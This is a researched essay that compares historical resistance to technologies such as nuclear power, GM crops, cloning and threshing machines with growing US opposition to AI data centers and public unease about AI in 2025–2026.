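AI Impacts, a research group, looks for historical cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group describes its method in *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to reduce global warming) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The list also includes genetically modified crops and human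 genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group hasn't studied.

American opposition to nuclear power began with individual sites. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organizations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) finds that these organizations never defeated nuclear power directly in national politics. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, no American company began a reactor that it later finished.

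The country burned coal and gas instead. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent up to about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution.

Other countries kept building reactors. France adopted a large nuclear program after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024).

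Forty percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). This is good evidence against the common view that the accident halted American reactor construction, but much weaker evidence against blaming the protest movement, which was more than a decade old by 1979.

The stronger rival explanation is economic. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), Koomey and Hultman note that electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3 percent. Utilities had planned for demand to double in ten years, but at the slower rate it would take 23. They normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980,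 which was ruinous for projects that needed years of borrowing before they earned anything. Builders had made matters worse by starting some reactors with only a tenth of the design finished.

These pressures would have reduced orders even without protests, but opposition probably added to costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that pro-environmental state politics was associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High interest rates and slow demand affected both kinds of plant, so they can't easily explain the difference. Still, this is a correlation, and the paper calls its evidence suggestive.

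The protesters may also have had help from nuclear power's competitors. Makarin and colleagues studied the aftermath of the much worse 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other newspapers. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power.

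An earlier paper, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large. American reactor orders had stopped eight years before Chernobyl, so the accident can't have started the halt there, but it may have helped prolong it. AI developers have fewer rich opponents like the fossil fuel industry. Publishers and film studios have reasons to oppose them, but several of the world's largest companies own, invest in or supply AI developers.

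The halt has partly reversed now that buyers will pay for the electricity. Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand* reports that the US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants, which had closed mainly because their power was too expensive. One is the Three Mile Island reactor that didn't melt down, which ran until 2019. Microsoft will be its main customer under a 20-year contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

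### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European consumers did not reject genetically modified (GM) food at first. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labeled tomato paste made from GM tomatoes in 1996, and it sold well. Opposition grew quickly over the next three years. Environmental groups campaigned against GM food, activists tore up trial fields, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. The supermarkets acted to protect their reputations before any law required it, which is close to what Miller expects of suppliers.

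Governments followed in June 1999, when several European Union members said they would block new approvals of GM organisms until the EU tightened its rules on labeling and tracing. The EU approved none from late 1998 until May 2004. Approvals for import then resumed, but cultivation never recovered. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and Spain grows most of it. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban even approved crops, and more than half did so.

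Genetically modified (GM) crops spread widely outside Europe. More than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant is GM. Europe itself imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly from GM crops, to feed its animals. Some research also left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

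Moral objections were only part of the reason Europeans refused GM crops. In 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. This damaged trust in food regulators just as GM crops arrived. The first GM crops also offered shoppers very little, because they mainly saved farmers money on pests and weeds, and the insect that the approved maize resists is a much bigger problem in Spain than in northern Europe. Europeans could refuse the crops with little visible loss, especially while they kept importing GM feed.

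Even this resistance has begun to weaken. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

### Human reproductive cloning

Human cloning fits Miller's theory best. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans, and scientists, religious leaders and politicians of most parties condemned it. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has never passed a federal law specifically banning human cloning. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is no credible evidence of a cloned baby.

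Researchers and companies have used the technique for other purposes, such as cloning farm animals, horses and pets. In 2013 scientists made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but Japanese researchers had found in 2006 a less controversial way to make similar cells, by reprogramming ordinary adult cells.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay in human cloning was due to stigma. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, 79 embryos produced two healthy animals. Any doctor who tried this with people would probably have caused many miscarriages and perhaps severe disabilities. Few people want a clone in any case, since in vitro fertilization and donated eggs or sperm allow most infertile couples to have children.

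A similar taboo did not stop the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, despite a broad consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist has openly followed him. A few gene-edited children don't create an industry, so the taboo still largely works. A single laboratory that ignored a taboo on AGI could have a much larger effect, because anyone can copy a finished model.

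Geoengineering shows how quickly a scientific taboo can collapse. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. For years climate scientists hardly wrote about it. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small field can enforce a taboo because everyone depends on the good opinion of a few prominent people, which also means that one of them can end it. AI Impacts doubts that such a taboo could work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

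### Machine-breaking in England

The Swing riots are the best test of Miller's claim that job losses lead to a backlash. Between 1830 and 1832, English farm laborers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks.

Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspapers and farming surveys to locate these machines and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 percent of those without.

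Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines. These parishes had not been more prone to unrest before 1830, but they then had more riots, which is good evidence that the machines helped to cause them. The size of the effect is much less certain. In a simple comparison, each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots, while the method based on soil gives more than six.

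The machines provoked less unrest where people could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. This supports Miller's view that job losses can provoke a backlash, but suggests that the reaction to AI will depend heavily on whether displaced workers can find new jobs.

The rioters had some success. Many farmers agreed to pay a minimum wage, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm judged that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". In an earlier version of the research, *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), Voth and Caprettini tried to measure the delay. From 1832 to 1853, a parish at an average distance from the attacks adopted 42 percent more labor-saving machinery than a parish where they took place. The more distant parish also had a third more inventors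 in the ten years after the riots.

These results deserve less confidence than the link between machines and riots, and the main text of the 2020 article leaves them out. Voth and Caprettini counted machines in newspaper advertisements, and farmers who feared arson had good reason not to advertise theirs. Even before the riots, most machines did not appear in advertisements. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had earlier advertisements that mentioned one. Farmers in the affected areas may also have had plenty of cheap labor, which would have made machines less attractive.

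The delay was local. Farmers elsewhere kept buying machines, and steam-powered threshing spread widely in the middle of the century. The government sided with the owners, sending in troops and setting up a special commission that passed 252 death sentences. The rioters relied on fear rather than moral stigma, and Miller himself thinks violence would damage a movement against AI because the movement would lose the moral high ground.

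### When resistance lasted

Resistance tended to last when a technology needed a few visible sites, when its developers could not proceed without public consent, when private companies had little to gain, and when countries agreed. None of the historical cases fully met all four conditions, but cloning came closest and threshing machines were furthest away. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

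| Technology | Few visible sites | Needed public consent | Modest private gain | Agreement across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes | Yes, through licenses and local approval | Mostly | No |
| GM crops in Europe | Partly: many fields, few seed companies | Yes, from governments and shoppers | Yes, in most of Europe | Only within much of the EU |
| Human cloning | Mostly: specialist clinics | Yes, from doctors, patients and lawmakers | Yes | Broad |
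| Threshing machines in England | No | No | Partly | No |
| AI | Only for the largest systems | Partly | No | No |

The largest data centers are as conspicuous as nuclear plants. But while a regulator can recognize a half-built reactor, AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Blocking a reactor prevents the electricity it would have generated, whereas a developer that can't build a data center in one town can often do the same computing in another. Better methods also reduce the need for the largest sites.

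Public resistance achieves more when a technology needs people's consent. American nuclear plants needed licenses, and GM food needed shoppers willing to buy it. The French government started its nuclear program without a public debate, and protests there achieved much less than in the United States. AI developers need permission for buildings and power lines, but not to train a new model or use it in their own research. Customers who refuse to use AI only reduce the developers' revenue.

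A regulator might slow AI, but only if lawmakers gave it the power to block development. Ethics boards, which can refuse medical trials, have kept trials that deliberately infect volunteers rare, even though AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. A board gets blamed if a volunteer dies but gets little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so it has good reason to be cautious. An AI regulator with similar power might behave the same way.

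AI Impacts considers private gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases prove much. Most of the benefits of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, so no company had a strong reason to fight for them. Even the $16 billion a year that the United States might have saved on electricity is about 4 percent of what Americans spend on it. The five largest cloud companies are investing over 45 times that $16 billion in 2026. Although investment isn't profit, the amount indicates how hard these companies are likely to fight.

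When countries disagreed about a technology, resistance mostly moved it from one country to another. China builds nuclear reactors, and Europe buys genetically modified soy from the United States and Brazil. AI would be even easier to import, because people can use a model over the internet without a data center in their own country. A country that turned against AI could considerably slow its own deployment, but it would slow progress much less unless it was home to the leading laboratories. The United States is, so hostility there matters more than almost anywhere else.

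Resistance in one country can still slow a technology everywhere if developers learn by building it. For many technologies, each doubling of total production reduces the cost by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, five doublings bring the cost down to about a third of its original level, but two only bring it down to 64 percent. AI Impacts thinks nuclear power missed out on cost reductions in this way because fewer plants were built. The effect is uncertain even there, since costs also rose in France, despite its large building program. AI Impacts is also unsure how far the effect applies to AI, which developers may be able to improve with little public deployment.

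Past cases give opponents of AI some reason to think they can still act in time. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the cases for AI Impacts, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of existing technology. Opponents of human cloning acted before anyone had cloned a person and before any company depended on doing so. It is too late to act that early against today's language models, but AGI, as Miller uses the term, would go beyond them, and governments could still try to stop developers from building it.

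## Opposition to data centers and its effect on computing supply

AI developers need local permits for the data centers that house their chips. Since early 2025, Americans who live near proposed sites have stopped or delayed projects that developers valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. Over roughly the same period, the pace of data center construction in the United States doubled.

### How opponents stop a project

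Data center developers often choose farmland, which the local council has to rezone before construction. The council can refuse, pass a moratorium (a temporary halt on new projects while it writes rules), or change its zoning code to exclude large data centers. Relae, a climate company that tracks cancellations, counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped between July and September 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments denied seven and ruled out four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (TechRadar, 2026).

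Officials who support a data center project can lose their jobs. On November 3, 2026, about 67 percent of voters in Piqua, Ohio, backed a city charter amendment aimed at Meta's planned 1.4-gigawatt campus. Voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks such projects.

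Residents challenge approvals in court, and developers challenge refusals. In Archbald, a small borough in Pennsylvania, developers want to build six campuses with about 50 buildings in total. One developer sued, and another tried to bar six of the seven council members from taking part in the decision, according to the Associated Press's *Governors' Races are Being Increasingly Buffeted by The Toxic Politics* (2026).

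State agencies can block a project's power supply even when the town wants the project. Cleanview (2026) reports that New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building there. The pipeline would have fueled a 2.45-gigawatt power plant on the site. Most of the campus was still under construction in November, and its gas plant also lacked an air permit.

### A township that said no

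A project in Saline Township, Michigan, went through most of these stages. The property developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center campus of more than a gigawatt on about 575 acres of farmland. In September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land. Related and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land.

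The township settled in October, letting Related build in return for about $14 million, mostly for local fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that they would use the campus. In December the state's utility regulator approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that Michigan's attorney general had asked for.

Satellite images in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) show that builders started the first building in May 2026, the second in June and the third in October. The board's refusal had delayed the zoning by about a month, and the settlement cost very little for a project worth billions. A small township has little power to refuse a project if it can't afford to defend the refusal in court.

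### What the counts include

A count of delayed projects is a poor measure of how much computing capacity the country has lost, because a delayed project may later be built, made smaller or cancelled. The Saline Township project, for example, could reasonably have been counted as blocked in September 2025, but not a month later. A cancellation is more final, though the developer may still build somewhere else.

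Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) reported a higher total for that quarter than for all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) report a still higher total for the first quarter of 2026, close to that for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a figure for the second quarter of 2026 that is about half the first-quarter total.

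Heatmap Pro, a data service run by a climate news site, counts only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports its figures for 2026, and *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports those for 2025. Relae also counts cancellations.

| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
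|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | | $156 billion |
| All of 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | At least 25 (4.7 gigawatts) | |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
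| January–June 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | | About $130 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | | About $130 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

These figures can't be added together, because a project that opponents delayed in February and the developer canceled in August could be in both Data Center Watch's figure for the first quarter and Heatmap's for the third. The trackers also disagree about cancellations, with Heatmap's value for the third quarter of 2026 twice Relae's.

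Part of the difference may come from how they estimate a project's value. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap thinks its total is too low. A few very large projects can also account for much of a quarter's total. *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter* reports 20 projects for spring 2025, worth an average of $4.9 billion each. The 75 in early 2026 averaged $1.7 billion.

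Some of the lost projects were never likely to be built. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said his administration had counted reports of more than 100 proposals in the state, and that dozens of them probably lacked financing, power or customers. Canceling a proposal like that doesn't deprive the industry of any real capacity. SemiAnalysis similarly criticizes people who treat press releases for gigawatt-sized sites as real capacity and then report huge losses when the sites don't appear.

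Opposition was not necessarily fading when Data Center Watch's figures fell between the first and second quarters of 2026. Half of Heatmap's cancellations for the year, by value, came in the third quarter, as one would expect if many of the earlier delays ended in cancellation. Heatmap reports that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually canceled. Both organizations sell detailed data on opposition, so neither has much reason to understate it.

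### What opponents object to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. The survey, from March 2026, was Gallup's first to ask about data centers. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

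Other polls also show that opposition has grown, though their levels differ. *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (Thubron, 2026) reports that a Heatmap poll found 42 percent opposed in August 2025 and 71 percent nine months later. By August 2026 the figure was 75 percent. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a rise from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Annenberg's figures are probably lower than Gallup's because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did.

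Most opponents worry about how a data center would affect their area. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with water and energy each named by 18 percent. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. AI itself was one of the less common reasons.

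The Annenberg surveys support this. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. People who used AI almost every day were much more optimistic about its effects than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 60 and 64 percent.

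This is quite different from the moral stigma that Geoffrey Miller expected. Someone who thinks AI is evil would object to a data center anywhere, whereas someone worried about their well running dry may be satisfied if the developer uses less water or builds in another county. Local opposition can therefore grow strong without turning people against AI research. However, people who expect little good from AI may be less willing to put up with the noise and the bills, and the polls can't rule this out.

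### Moratoriums and the November elections

Opponents of data centers first won in towns and then sought statewide restrictions. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 data center bills filed in the first six weeks of 2026 and statewide moratoriums proposed in 14 states. Maine came closest to enacting one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium after the legislature approved it.

The first statewide pauses came from governors instead. New York's Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year pause in July. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, suspended approvals for new grid connections while regulators audited the projects waiting for power, and in September he extended the pause to state permits.

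On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They chose limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted against an extra review for data centers.

Some reports overstated these results. Many measures apply only to large sites, typically those above 25 megawatts, or last for a short period such as 180 days, but Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that all the other places banned data centers or halted every planned facility. A few measures are much stricter. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another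 public vote can reverse it.

Cleanview estimates that the measures directly affect only about 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of planned capacity, although that covers only projects with a reported size. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals. The results are a poor guide to opinion in other towns, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which come from places with organized opponents.

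The elections for governor matter much more. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 159 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total. Texas alone has 88 gigawatts, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a pause for data centers that don't meet certain conditions, such as paying all their utility costs and supplying their own energy.

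These promises are for pauses rather than permanent bans, and the length of each pause depends on laws that nobody has written yet. Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio, so the new governors will have to negotiate with them. That could make a pause shorter, or much longer if the two sides can't agree on what should end it.

### Has supply fallen?

So far, opposition has not reduced the data center capacity that American developers are building. Cleanview counts 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. Developers started 38 gigawatts in the past 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield found that capacity under construction grew 48 percent between December and June, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

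Heatmap's data allow a rough estimate of how much planned capacity developers have canceled. The projects canceled in 2025 totaled at least 4.7 gigawatts. Those canceled in the third quarter of 2026 were worth more than all the projects canceled in 2025, and they made up half the value canceled in the first nine months of 2026. If a gigawatt cost about the same in both years, developers canceled at least 9.4 gigawatts in those nine months. That figure leaves out the 40 percent of projects that don't disclose a cost. If those are as large as the others, the total is about 16 gigawatts.

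The estimated 10 to 16 gigawatts equals roughly a sixth to a quarter of the capacity under construction. But it is only 3 to 4 percent of the about 387 gigawatts that developers have planned but not started, by Cleanview's figures. At the current pace, developers would take ten years to start all of it. With so many other sites available, a developer that loses one can often use its chips and equipment at another. The net loss of future capacity is therefore probably well below 10 gigawatts so far, though the counts are too rough for a precise figure.

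Cancellations also take time to affect supply. Data centers usually take two years to go from approval to first operation, so most projects canceled in 2026 would not have opened until 2028 or later. Opposition to these projects has therefore had little effect on today's operating capacity.

The first possible sign of a slowdown came in the summer. Developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, down 28 percent from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the previous quarter but still 55 percent more than a year earlier. The number of new buildings fell from 96 to 65. The Texas and New York pauses may have contributed, but construction also depends on the supply of power and equipment, and the satellite data can't establish the cause because they show only when work began.

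They recovered in October to 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record. The recovery depended heavily on three very large buildings, which made up 35 percent of the total. One was at Abilene, Texas, where the state's pause was already in force. This fits the view of Gordon Johnson, an analyst quoted in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse), that Texas projects with power, permits and steel will go ahead. He expects projects with power but no environmental permit to slip by 12 to 18 months.

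### Opposition and other causes of delay

Data centers are also delayed for reasons other than opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 American data centers due that year would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists the causes as limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations at that point and that most of the affected projects were just late.

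Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much of the delay comes from each cause. Relae's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are the clearest evidence that opposition can be decisive, because local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects. Developers withdrew the other five, and those cases are harder to interpret because a developer facing protests may also have failed to find power or a tenant.

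Losing a data center doesn't necessarily reduce the computing available when chips are scarcer than buildings, as they were in spring 2026. Opposition would have a larger effect if chip production caught up and sites became the main limit.

Opposition can also make a power shortage worse. Developers can bypass the grid by building on-site gas plants, but these need air permits, which the governor's administration issues in many states. In the nine states whose governors support a pause, 56 gigawatts of planned capacity include on-site gas, 45 of them in Texas. A governor who delays the permits could force these projects to wait for a grid connection.

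Scarce power also adds to the opposition, because it tends to raise electricity prices and residents blame data centers for their bills. In Heatmap's polling, the share of people who blamed data centers for rising electricity costs grew from 28 to 53 percent in nine months.

### Where the projects go

Developers can move some projects to other states. Candidates who wanted a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. Johnson expects Texas projects with neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". The largest data center building started in October was a 720-megawatt one for Anthropic in West Virginia, well outside the traditional hubs.

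There are few documented cases of a project moving after local opposition. In one, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. It said it would look for another site in the area, and in January 2026 neighboring Mount Pleasant, where it was already building, approved 15 more of its data centers. Heatmap's and Relae's totals don't show how many canceled projects reappeared elsewhere, so they probably overstate the national loss.

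Moving a project requires new land, permits and a new power contract, and it becomes harder when many states impose limits at once. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent of the American capacity due to open in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis, and no single state could quickly replace it. OpenAI seems especially exposed because all the capacity it has planned but not yet started is in states whose new governors support a pause.

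When a country restricts new data centers, construction can easily move across the border. Singapore's government stopped approving them from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power and land, not in response to public protest. Developers kept the computing in the region by turning to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, which became one of the largest data center hubs in Southeast Asia.

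### What the industry offers

AI companies have responded mainly by offering to cover more of the local costs. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the energy their data centers use rather than pass the cost on to local customers. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI published further commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules", according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026).

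Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that a year's delay costs the companies more than a doubling of electricity prices would. If residents mostly object to higher bills, paying those bills is therefore a cheap way to get permission sooner. Similarly, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think new rules in Texas in 2027 are more likely to raise the cost of building than to seriously restrict capacity.

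Opposition in Heatmap's polls still rose from 51 percent shortly before the pledge to 71 percent a couple of months after it. The pledge is hard to enforce, so residents may not have believed it. Money also can't replace farmland or a scarce water supply.

Supporters argue that towns gain jobs and tax revenue. Among Americans who would welcome a local data center, 55 percent mention jobs. Labor unions have generally been more favorable because construction pays well. President Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor". Even so, most Republicans in the Annenberg survey oppose local data centers.

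### Opposition in other countries

Opposition to data centers is best documented in the United States, but residents stopped a major project in the Netherlands earlier. In December 2021, the town council of Zeewolde approved a Meta data center that would have been the country's largest. Opponents won the local election in March 2022, and Meta abandoned the project that summer. The Dutch government had meanwhile paused new permits for the largest data centers for nine months.

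In 2026 Data Center Watch began tracking similar campaigns in Europe, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere. Residents there raise many of the same concerns about power and water. Governments have started to respond. Scottish ministers now review every planning application for a data center above 50 megawatts (Capacity, 2026).

None of these countries has nearly as much AI computing as the United States, so their restrictions have had little effect on world supply so far. The restrictions could matter more if American developers started looking abroad for sites they can't get at home. Some countries still want data centers, and in the week of the American elections, Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia.

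## Resistance to the use of AI by the public, workers and lawmakers

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but a growing number use it. In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast", as did 70 percent of adults under 30 and 60 percent of those aged 60 or over.

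In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

Other polls suggest that opinion worsened earlier and then changed little. Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. That share rose to 52 percent in 2023 and was the same in June 2026.

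People in much of Asia view AI far more favorably than Americans do. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans see AI's present effect on society as mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive.

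ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew from 400 million in February 2025 to 1.2 billion by autumn 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people now pay for it.

### Does dislike reduce use?

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that distrust slows the adoption of a new technology and leads to calls for regulation. Distrust could be slowing adoption even as AI use rises, because use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

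A good test of whether people's opinion of AI affects how much they use it would change their opinion without changing how useful AI is to them. For example, researchers could show a documentary about AI's harms to a random half of a group and then record everyone's use for several months. The available evidence is weaker because it comes mostly from comparing people who already like AI with people who don't.

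*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) draws on British surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. About 21 percent of men and 16 percent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society and exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally skilled people with strong worries. This suggests that worry deters women more than men.

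Stephany and Duszynski also matched similar people across the two years and found that greater optimism was associated with larger increases in women's use of AI. But each year's survey covered different people, so the results can't show whether a change of mind led anyone to start using AI. Someone who tries a chatbot and likes it may also become more optimistic.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an elite American college, gives an indication of how much attitudes affect the use of AI. Students described what had influenced their use of AI, and software rated each answer as positive or negative. Between 83 and 92 percent of students with negative answers had used AI at some point, compared with nearly all of those with positive answers. The gap was larger for academic work, where 69 to 85 percent of students with negative answers had used AI, compared with 87 to 100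 percent of those with positive answers. Even these differences may exaggerate the effect of attitudes, since a student explaining why they avoided AI would naturally write something negative.

Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older Americans, but they use chatbots more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 or over. Yet 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 or over. Young people have more schoolwork and office work that a chatbot can do, and this evidently outweighs their low opinion of AI.

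Some people use AI even when they think it is wrong. In *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in their writing, one participant kept using it despite a strict course ban and said the ban was only "creating moral conflict". Another was uncomfortable admitting the full extent of their use to an instructor who allowed AI. If many people are reluctant to admit how much they use AI, surveys will understate use and make bans look more effective than they are.

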